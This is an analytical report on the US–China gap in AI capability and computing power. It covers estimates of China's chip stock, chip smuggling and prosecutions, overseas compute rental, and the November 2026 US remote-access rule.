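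Other evidence from the autumn is mixed. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 per cent in October, the lowest on record. By late November, Ahmed (2026) was warning in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a test of tax work, the best American model passed 10.8 per cent of attempts and the best Chinese model passed 1.6 per cent. The test is narrow and several American models also scored below 5 per cent, so the result is weak evidence of a gap in general capability.

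### Is there a trend?

Measured in points, the gap has swung widely but has not closed. It was 9.2 points at the end of 2023, 9.6 at the end of 2024 and 8.6 at the end of 2025. Chinese releases cut it to about three points in May 2024, January 2025 and July 2025, and to about five in July 2026. Each time, American releases widened it again, to nearly 11 points in April 2026 and probably to 13 or more in November. That would be the widest gap since 2023, but a strong Chinese release could sharply narrow it again.

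Measured in months, the gap shrank, mostly in 2024. Chinese developers took 15 months to come within a point of GPT-4 and four months to beat o1-mini. They took five to nine months to beat the later models in the table, with no clear trend. The claim that China is steadily catching up therefore relies heavily on the comparison with GPT-4.

That comparison also understates how far China is behind, because a month of lag now represents a larger difference in capability. Epoch AI found that progress on the index sped up by 90 per cent in April 2024. The recent rate is 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

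On April 30 in both 2024 and 2026, the best American model was 10.5 to 11 points ahead of the best Chinese one. That difference in capability amounted to a lag of more than 13 months in 2024, but only five to seven months in 2026. The 2024 figures are less certain because Epoch AI has no score for some Chinese models of the period, such as Alibaba's Qwen1.5-72B, and one of them may have been better than the model counted here.

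A seven-month lag equalled about 3.5 points at the older pace and equals about 8 at the newer one. Epoch AI's early rule of thumb was that five points correspond to a doubling in the length of tasks a model can complete. By that rule, the leader could once complete tasks about 1.6 times as long as the follower could, and can now complete tasks three times as long. If American models kept improving at their June to November 2026 pace, a seven-month lag would equal 16 points.

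## How much computing power does China have?

Two estimates published in spring 2026 in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, put China's computing power at nearly 3 million H100 equivalents (H100e), including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Aqib Zakaria based his estimate on the supply of chips, and Nick Corvino based his on the work that chips do. They compared their totals only after finishing.

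### Counting chips

In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Zakaria added up four sources:

| Source of chips | Estimate (H100e) | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rental abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

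Corvino's article gives Zakaria's total as 2.7 million, a trivial difference given the range. Without rented chips, the total is about 1.8 million. Zakaria is most confident about legal purchases, because the sellers are public companies, and least confident about rentals. Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100e from Chinese designers. The count includes any chips that have burned out.

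A rough check on the 1.8 million estimate comes from a Chinese government speech, cited by a reader commenting on the article, that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. One petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second, about what an H100 achieves in 16-bit arithmetic and half of what it achieves in 8-bit. The official figure is therefore equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s if it refers to 16-bit speed, close to the 1.8 million estimate, but only about 800,000 if it refers to 8-bit speed.

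### Counting workloads

In ChinaTalk's demand-side analysis, Corvino first estimates that serving users takes 237,000 H100 equivalents running continuously. Business customers are the largest group, needing about 50,000 if Chinese businesses use 40 per cent as much AI as American ones, as Corvino assumes. Some 300 million casual users need only about 1,000. Corvino is least confident in the estimate of 45,000 for surveillance, military and industrial uses.

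For training, Corvino took the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model, raised them by half in case of under-reporting, and scaled up to 20 developers of various sizes. With video and other models added, the total is 298 million H100e-hours a year. Corvino assumed that training chips run for four months a year at 80 per cent utilisation, or 2,336 hours. The rest is arithmetic:

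237,000 ÷ 0.55 = 431,000 H100e installed to serve users

298 million ÷ 2,336 = 128,000 H100e installed for training

(431,000 + 128,000) ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million H100e in all

The 55 per cent is the share of installed serving chips that are busy at a given moment. The 20 per cent is the share of all China's chips that are in use, which allows for those in transit, in reserve or idle between training runs. Dividing by 20 per cent multiplies the total by five, and that percentage is based on conversations and commonly proposed ranges. At 10 per cent the total would be 5.6 million, and at 30 per cent 1.9 million.

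The calculation also seems to count some idle time twice, because the 559,000 chips in the last step already include idle ones. On average, only about 271,000 are working at any one time, and dividing that number by 20 per cent gives 1.4 million. The close match between the two totals is therefore partly luck, as Corvino acknowledges it might be, and the supply count is the better guide.

Corvino's method covers Chinese developers' work wherever they do it, so the result implicitly includes rented chips as well as owned ones, without separating the two. The article nevertheless calls the result China's chip stock.

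### China's share of the world's compute

Epoch AI estimates that chip designers had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running. China's 2.8 million would be 14 per cent of the total sold. Yet Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5 per cent.

The two figures differ mainly because they include different chips. Epoch AI's share leaves out smuggled chips, rented chips and chips from Chinese designers other than Huawei. Zakaria's figures for legal purchases and Huawei chips alone add up to 1.16 million H100e, or about 6 per cent, so the two sources nearly agree on the chips that both include.

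The next table compares China's computing power with that of American companies at the end of 2025. Some chips are counted in more than one row because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from the large owners. The figures for individual developers come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

| Holder or user | Million H100e |
|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle (owned) | 14 |
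| Google alone (owned) | 5 |
| China, including rented chips | 2.8 |
| China, excluding rented chips | 1.8 |
| OpenAI (used) | 1.7 |
| Google DeepMind (used) | 1.6 |
| Anthropic (used) | 1.2 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs (used) | 1.0 |
| SpaceXAI (used) | 0.6 |

OpenAI alone used about as much computing power as there was in all of China. The estimate for OpenAI could be off by more than a quarter in either direction, but its use would still be large relative to China's total.

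These figures are a year old, and the computing power of newly sold chips doubles every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The world's total capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, and if it grew as fast during 2026, it will reach about 50 million H100e by the end of December. In the third quarter alone, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of the chips it makes for Google, more than Zakaria counted in all of China. In October 2026, Epoch AI published a customs-based estimate that 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China.

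### What Nvidia sold to China legally

China bought about 200,000 of Nvidia's A100s before the first export controls, by Zakaria's count. Chinese companies then bought nearly 240,000 H800s and A800s (A100s with slower links) before Washington restricted those too. They went on to buy about 1.5 million H20s before the April 2025 licence requirement. At around $12,000 each, the H20s would have cost roughly $18 billion.

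H20s make up three quarters of the chips in Zakaria's legal tally but less than half of its computing power. An H20 is arguably better than an H100 for serving models, and counting each as a full H100 would raise China's total from 2.8 million to about 4.1 million H100 equivalents. But measuring chips by how well they serve models would also raise the American total, since the latest chips have improved more at serving than at arithmetic.

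According to *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied President Trump against the H20 restriction, warning that it would cost the company $5.5 billion. After Washington relented in July 2025, Chinese regulators banned purchases of the H20 and of another reduced Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), by IFP, an American think tank that opposed such sales, suggests that Beijing may have wanted to promote Chinese chips or to gain leverage to obtain a better American one.

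Something similar happened with the H200, which Washington made eligible for licences in January 2026. Nvidia had to route the chips through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 per cent tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Chinese customs officials initially blocked the imports, TIME reported. In July, Beijing was preparing to allow limited purchases to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck", as analysts put it in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026). That month, a US official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026).

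ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s that summer, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). American licences apparently allowed up to 100,000 per company, but James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most had to stay outside the mainland. According to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*, most had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the power to run them.

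On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped shipping the chips to China. In its latest quarter, Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion of Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200 (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). That was about 2 per cent of its $115.8 billion in quarterly revenue (Wraight, 2026, *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn*). At $25,000 to $40,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would have bought 60,000 to 96,000 H200s.

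### A forecast that depended on both governments

Erich Grunewald, co-author of an earlier estimate of chip smuggling, had expected far more, forecasting that China would acquire computing power equal to about 320,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, with a 90 per cent range of 150,000 to 600,000. Licensed H200s would supply about 60 per cent of it and Huawei's domestic production about 25 per cent. The rest would come from smuggling and from Huawei chips made illegally abroad. A B300 does about two and a half times as much arithmetic as an H100, so the forecast implies around 800,000 H100e in total, including nearly half a million H200s.

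China probably got less than a fifth of that many H200s. If the rest of the forecast was right, the chips supplied 16 to 23 per cent of its new compute, rather than the predicted 60 per cent. Washington had approved more than ten buyers, whose allowances could have totalled a million chips, so for most of the year Beijing's limits restricted supply more than Washington's did.

Larger chip sales to China could have narrowed the US lead considerably. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) calculated that buying 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. IFP estimated that the United States would gain 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 with no exports or smuggling, about 11 times as much with some smuggling, and less than four times as much if Nvidia could sell China the B30A, a proposed chip with half the performance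 of a B300.

China's total at the end of 2026 is less certain. The 1.8 million H100e already in the country, plus the H200s that arrived and Grunewald's forecast for domestic and smuggled chips, comes to about 2.2 million. Applying Epoch AI's 10 per cent share for China to a world stock of 50 million gives 5 million. The higher figure is probably too high, because the 10 per cent is an average since 2022 and the share that Chinese companies own had been falling. The lower figure could easily be too low if smuggling or Huawei's output exceeded the forecast. Neither figure includes chips rented abroad.

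### Why a national total can mislead

A laboratory can train only on the chips it controls. Corvino's estimate covers five major Chinese laboratories, ten mid-sized ones and five state or military developers. If they shared 2.8 million H100e equally, each would have 140,000, less than a quarter of what SpaceXAI used. The real division is certainly less even, but many of the chips are also used for other work, such as recommending videos and products. American compute is also split among developers. The five in the table together used 6.1 million H100e, less than two fifths of the world's running capacity, but each still had a very large amount by Chinese standards.

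Chips scattered among many owners are hard to combine for one training run, because they must constantly exchange data. China's stock also includes several generations of Nvidia chips and products from at least ten Chinese designers, which need different software. Blablová and Rahman calculated that the 400,000 chips Huawei aimed to make in 2025 could in theory perform 10^28 operations a year. But they thought these chips were probably not enough to create leading models, because dozens of developers would share them, much of the chips' time would go to serving users, and large Huawei clusters had used their chips inefficiently.

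Individual sites show the same difference in scale. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible.

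The concentration of chips matters more for larger training runs. Training DeepSeek V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, equivalent to about 2,000 chips running for two months, which many Chinese companies could manage. Larger runs, and the experiments that precede them, take far more. OpenAI used roughly half its compute for research and training in 2025. Half of its year-end capacity would be about 870,000 H100e. To match that, a single Chinese developer would have needed nearly half of all the chips in China.

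## How many restricted chips reach China by smuggling?

In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 46 per cent higher than ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 and would be about a third of China's total compute. At the top of the range, most of China's AI compute would be smuggled. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

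Nobody can observe smuggling directly, so Epoch AI estimated it in two ways. One starts from chips that left legitimate supply chains outside China, and the other from the grey market inside China. A smuggled chip has to pass through both stages, so the two totals should roughly agree.

### Starting from diverted chips

Epoch AI collected 12 cases in which prosecutors or journalists reported diverted or missing chips. They add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up nearly 90 per cent of that, one involving employees of the American server maker Supermicro (141,000 H100e) and the other involving Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore (111,000).

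Some of these chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI therefore counts between half and all of the alleged Supermicro servers, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. It takes off about 20 per cent for inaccurate reports, then divides by the detection rate, the share of smuggling that becomes public. Its central assumption is 25 per cent, partly because about that share of tax evasion comes to light. Using the middle of each range gives a simplified version of the calculation:

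106,000 (Supermicro) + 55,000 (Megaspeed) + 30,000 (others) = 191,000 H100e

191,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000 H100e

Epoch AI's full simulation, which repeatedly draws random values for each uncertain input, gave a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The detection rate is the largest source of uncertainty. Changing only that rate in the simplified calculation has these effects:

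| Assumed detection rate | Total smuggled (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

The report's text gives a range of 10 to 80 per cent for this rate, but a footnote gives 10 to 60 per cent. The model probably used the footnote's range, because the footnote's median of 24.5 per cent is the geometric mean of 10 and 60. The discrepancy affects only the low end of the estimate.

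It may also be wrong to apply one detection rate to all smuggling, since investigators are more likely to notice a $2.5 billion scheme than a small parcel. If they have already found most of the large schemes, dividing by 25 per cent overestimates the total. A 25 per cent rate would mean that undetected smuggling equals more than three further schemes as large as the alleged Supermicro one, which is possible because investigations can take a long time to become public.

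### Starting from sellers in China

The second calculation multiplies the number of grey-market sellers by the number of chips each one handles. Selling restricted chips is legal within China, so sellers advertise and journalists can count them. In the summer of 2024, The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and The New York Times found nearly 100. Epoch AI assumes that there were 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, and that most of them handled about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It allows for larger sellers from April to July 2025, when the H20 first needed a licence, because the Financial Times reported that one company sold almost $400 million of chips in that period.

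Typical values within the 2024 ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each:

75 × 1,600 = 120,000 chips

120,000 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 146,000 chips

Epoch AI thinks 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, with end users arranging the rest themselves. The full simulation, which also allows for a few very large sellers, gave a median of 700,000 H100e for the two years combined, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

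Epoch AI then averaged the random draws from the two simulations, giving more weight to the one based on diversion. The result, 660,000, is still closer to the other simulation's median because both distributions include some very high values, which pull the average up. Averaging also narrows the range, so its lower end, 290,000, is above that of either simulation. The narrower range would be fully justified only if the two simulations had independent errors, but they share some news reports and probably some of the same chips, so the true uncertainty is likely to be wider.

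### How other estimates compare

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated how many restricted chips were smuggled into China in 2024, and ChinaTalk extended the estimate to 2025. The table gives medians, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets.

| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | – | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
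| Chips, 2025 | – | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| H100e, 2025 | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| H100e, both years | – | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Epoch AI's total is higher partly because Epoch counts more chips and partly because it assumes more of them were newer models. It estimates that the faster Blackwells made up around half of the chips smuggled in 2025.

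The three estimates are similar, but this is only weak evidence that they are right, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI modelled its seller calculation on CNAS's. As a separate check, CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) describes a search of three Chinese online marketplaces that found 132 listings for restricted chips, which implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS warns that these data are probably unreliable.

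Trade statistics offer more independent evidence. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, September 2026) compares Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the price per H100e in the alleged Supermicro scheme, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100e. Countries' trade records often disagree for reasons other than smuggling, and some of these servers may belong to cases Epoch AI had already counted. Still, a discrepancy this large on one route makes a total in the hundreds of thousands more plausible.

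*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 1.5 gigawatts would power about 1.1 million of them. That estimate is above Epoch AI's median but within its range, and it may include chips that arrived in 2026.

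### What prosecutors have proved

In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people linked to Supermicro with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of servers to China. They allege that the group sold the servers to a company in Southeast Asia, which passed most of them on, and used dummy servers to deceive auditors. Prosecutors state in the indictment that $510 million of servers reached China in April and May 2025, but other passages imply that the total was at least half of the $2.5 billion.

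One defendant, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls (China Economic Review, *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China*, 2026). His plea confirms that there was a scheme, but not that it was as large as alleged. Supermicro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty, and the third defendant has not appeared in court (Constantin, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Supermicro is not a defendant. Liaw's trial has moved to March 2027 (Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026).

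The case against Megaspeed is weaker. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so could be in China, in storage or somewhere else. In the simplified calculation above, Epoch AI's diversion total would be 790,000 H100e if they all went to China and 435,000 if none did.

The US government has been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, and the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, according to Greenwood and Cameron's *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*. Singapore is separately investigating whether the company made false declarations when it bought servers. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. But Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers, according to the Council on Foreign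 Relations' *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

### Could smuggling grow enough to affect the lead?

Smuggled chips cost about 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so the same budget buys between half and two thirds as many. The Financial Times' reporting on the 2025 grey market implies a price of about $23,000 per H100e, or $23 billion for a million. The price alone would probably not stop a large company that had no legal way to buy the same chips.

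Assembling enough chips in one place for a frontier training run, which takes tens of thousands, is harder. One seller told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found similarly small lots in official records. Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, and 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia were worth $13.4 million in total. Such purchases suit research and small experiments. Larger orders attract attention, and one for $120 million led Nvidia to carry out an on-site inspection.

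Smuggled servers also come without the manufacturer's normal warranty and repairs, so owners have to find their own technicians and spare parts. Broken machines disrupt a large training run more than they disrupt a collection of small jobs.

Even so, leading developers may be getting restricted chips in useful numbers. The US government says Moonshot AI bought Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds to help train its models (Ferreira, 2026, *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*). If so, smuggling may already have contributed to the best Chinese model of the summer.

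But smuggling would have to grow very fast just to keep up with legal sales elsewhere. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 was 480,000 H100e, about 4 per cent of the computing power added worldwide that year. If the world adds 30 million H100e in 2026, smugglers would have to deliver about 1.2 million to keep the same share. Newer chips would help, because each has more computing power. Even if a single Chinese developer received all 1.2 million, it would have only about as much compute as Anthropic used at the end of 2025. Smuggling can help a Chinese developer stay close to the frontier, but it is unlikely to give that developer more compute than its American rivals have.

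### Enforcement up to December 2026

Prosecutions have become more frequent. A week before Sun's plea, the United States announced the arrest of Greg Lui, a Californian accused of sending more than $300 million worth of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore (Popa 2026, *US charges man with smuggling $300mn of AI servers to China*). The penalties may still be small compared with the profits. CNAS calculated in 2025 that smugglers had probably made $140 million from three reported deals, more than twice what the Bureau of Industry and Security spent on enforcing export controls in a year.

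Malaysia has required permits for shipments of American AI chips since 2025. Its customs officers seized 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur airport in June 2026 (The Straits Times, *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*, 2026). They later intercepted another shipment, worth $12.2 million (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026). The two seizures together were worth less than 1 per cent of the $3.2 billion discrepancy in the trade records.

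The November 2026 rule on remote access also requires a licence for exports of AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. American officials can therefore examine a buyer like Megaspeed before the chips leave, instead of searching for them afterwards. But the Council on Foreign Relations points out that companies can still sell chips to Chinese firms inside the United States without a licence. One such firm, Aivres, was a main supplier to Megaspeed.

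Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). This was the first time he had acknowledged that smugglers had taken Nvidia's advanced chips to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). In May 2025, he had said there was no evidence of diversion.

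Huang's testimony did little to settle how many chips were involved, because he gave no figure for those sent to Megaspeed. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, denied believing that Megaspeed was diverting chips. The committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*).

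Location checks built into the chips could improve estimates of smuggling. CNAS proposed requiring owners outside the United States, as a condition of import, to prove periodically that their chips are not in China. One method is to measure how quickly a chip responds to a server in a known place. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a fast enough response proves that the chip is near the server. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the Senate in May 2025, would make location checks compulsory. Nvidia has already deployed software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, according to Huang's statement.

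Location checks would work best against large schemes that use apparently legitimate data centres, because thousands of chips would stop responding at once. Those schemes account for most of the smuggling investigators have found. The checks would be much less effective against chips already in China, whose owners have no reason to respond.

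## How much computing power do Chinese companies rent abroad?

Chinese companies can also use American chips by renting time on them in foreign data centres. Published estimates of how much they rent range from 670,000 to 9 million H100e. The actual figure at the end of 2025 was probably near 1 million, which is more than most estimates of smuggling.

### Why renting was legal

In January 2009, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued an opinion that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to its export rules. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The later chip controls did not change that position. A customer in Shenzhen could log in to a server in Malaysia and use its chips without the chips leaving the country. "US export controls restrict where a chip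 is shipped, not who uses it," the investor Stephen Wu said in China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026).

Sellers still needed a licence to supply chips to a company with a Chinese parent. ByteDance could therefore rent Blackwells abroad from a Malaysian or American owner, but could not freely buy the same chips for its own data centre there.

The US government may have left this gap open on purpose. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, pointed out that the agency could have attached conditions on remote access to its chip export licences but had not. Renting gave the government a view of what Chinese companies were doing and kept their money flowing to American suppliers. It also meant the government could cut off their access later.

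### Where the range comes from

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, reached the upper figure by starting with all the AI chips sold since 2022 and removing those that Chinese companies could not be renting:

| Step | H100e remaining |
|---|---|
| Chips sold worldwide, 2022 to 2025 | 20 million |
| Remove sales to China and to companies that are not cloud providers | 16 million |
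| Remove chips set aside for American frontier developers | 11 million |
| Sort through Nvidia's smaller customers | 9 million |

The upper figure, 9 million, includes every chip that anyone could rent. Chinese companies would reach it only if they were the sole customers of the world's commercial clouds, so it is a ceiling and far from a best guess. The lower figure, 670,000, covers only deals that journalists and companies have reported. King thinks the true number is likely to be close to 670,000 if the reports are accurate.

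The range is so wide because cloud providers do not publish how much they rent to Chinese customers and, as far as King knows, do not tell the US government either. ChinaTalk's estimate of about 1 million is more useful, though it is based on similar reporting.

Analysts also disagree about how much renting adds to China's domestic computing power. King's article suggests an increase of more than 60 per cent, which implies a domestic stock of about 1.1 million H100e. That is roughly ChinaTalk's count of legal purchases and Huawei chips alone. ChinaTalk's full domestic count, including smuggled chips, is 1.8 million. Renting 670,000 H100e would add 37 per cent to that, and renting 1 million would add 56 per cent. The think tank IFP puts the rented share of China's total at 23 per cent in 2026, rising to as much as 32 per cent in 2027, according to *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*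 (Garcia Herrero, 2026).

### Who rents, and from whom

About two thirds of this demand goes to Southeast Asia. Garcia Herrero estimates from known owners and tenants that 32 per cent of working data centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has links to China. The share would be 63 per cent if every unknown tenant were Chinese.

Several companies often sit between a chip and its user. In most of the region's data centres, a landlord supplies the building and power, and tenants bring in the servers. In one such arrangement, The New York Times found, a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in YTL's data centre in the Malaysian state of Johor, according to The Business Times. A chip seller who checks only the buyer or the building might never learn that Alibaba is using the chips.

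ByteDance is probably the largest customer. The two biggest data centre operators with Chinese links, Bridge and DayOne, are connected to China mainly through ByteDance. Fifteen Chinese banks have pledged $18.9 billion towards a ByteDance loan of nearly $30 billion, reportedly to pay for data centres in the region. ByteDance is also Oracle's largest customer, according to SemiAnalysis, and their biggest joint cluster, in Southeast Asia, could grow to the equivalent of 250,000 B300s. That would be about 625,000 H100e, nearly as much as King's lower bound for all Chinese companies combined.

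In December 2025, Tencent agreed to pay a cloud provider in Japan $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips, equivalent to about 34,000 H100s. According to the Carnegie Endowment, much of the capacity under construction in Southeast Asia is for Chinese customers on five- to seven-year contracts.

Moonshot AI, which is much smaller, has sought computing power in several places. White House adviser Michael Kratsios said in summer 2026 that it had gained access to high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand. By early November it was approaching European cloud companies, as Hess (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*. It mainly wanted chips for serving users but also asked about clusters for training, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*.

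### What the November 2026 rule requires

Kimi K3 drew Washington's attention to Chinese companies renting chips overseas. By August, a US agency was mapping how they did it (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*). Nvidia reportedly began to require its cloud partners to keep at least 51 per cent of their business non-Chinese (Downing, 2026, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*). On 12 November, The Business Times reported that Chinese companies were hurrying to reserve capacity before any new restrictions (*Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*, 2026). The rule came into force a week later.

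The rule requires a licence from anyone who knowingly exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to Chinese companies or their foreign subsidiaries. It does not redefine renting as an export. Morrison Foerster explains that this requirement applies worldwide, although some press reports describe it as a rule about five countries. The separate licence requirement for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil covers advanced chips regardless of who will use them, but excludes American-owned buyers.

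"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, which is about 750 H100s or 330 B200s. Tencent's Japanese deal is about 45 times that size. At 750 H100s, the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for training V3 would take five months:

2.8 million ÷ 750 ≈ 3,700 hours ≈ 155 days

So a Chinese company can still rent enough computing power for experiments, or to serve a modest number of users, but not enough to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by dividing a large cluster on paper. It is less clear whether the limit applies to each Chinese customer or to all of a data centre's Chinese customers together, since Morrison Foerster's summary refers to "companies" and Wiley's to "an entity". The rule's exception for commercial recommender systems, presumably the kind that choose which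 videos or products to show people, could matter a good deal to ByteDance.

Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for an operator that wants each new generation of Nvidia chips, but weaker for one that has all the chips it needs. The rule also covers later changes of use, so a data centre can't buy chips for local customers and then switch them to a Chinese customer.

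Enforcement will depend largely on whether sellers and data centres identify their customers. The rule requires them to check for direct and indirect Chinese ownership, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Intermediaries like Speedmatrix make ownership harder to check, and officials can't inspect remote access at a port as they can a shipment of servers.

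Data centres inside the United States may be a larger loophole because, as the Carnegie Endowment noted in May, selling chips to a company there is not an export. The new rule still applies to exports and transfers abroad, so it may not stop a Chinese developer from renting computing power in the United States.

### First effects

The Business Times reported on 26 November, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. This is the worst case, since small rentals remain legal and Washington could grant licences. A one-year interval would move the next major release after K3 from January to July 2027. If American models keep gaining 14 points a year on the ECI, they will gain another seven in those six months.

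Moonshot has cancelled a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). At the hourly price in late November, $150 million would have rented about 2,400 B300s for a year.

Asian data centres that had planned to serve Chinese companies began offering the capacity to American ones. The price of renting a B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November, according to an index described in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026). The index belongs to Liquid Compute, a start-up that is building an exchange for computing power. The 7 per cent fall is small compared with the rise from $4.55 over the previous year. But if the capacity does go to American developers, the rule will widen the compute gap by giving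 them more computing power as well as leaving Chinese companies with less.

Grey-market prices inside China, by contrast, appear to have risen. Early in November, Downing reported a price of $2.8 million for a rack of B300s. Later that month, Stan reported up to $3.4 million for a B300 server in Shenzhen. The two reports may not describe identical machines, but prices would probably rise if companies that can no longer rent abroad turned to smugglers.

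Malaysia has told 117 approved data centre projects to comply. It has also advised operators not to serve seven companies on American blacklists, including Megaspeed, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026).

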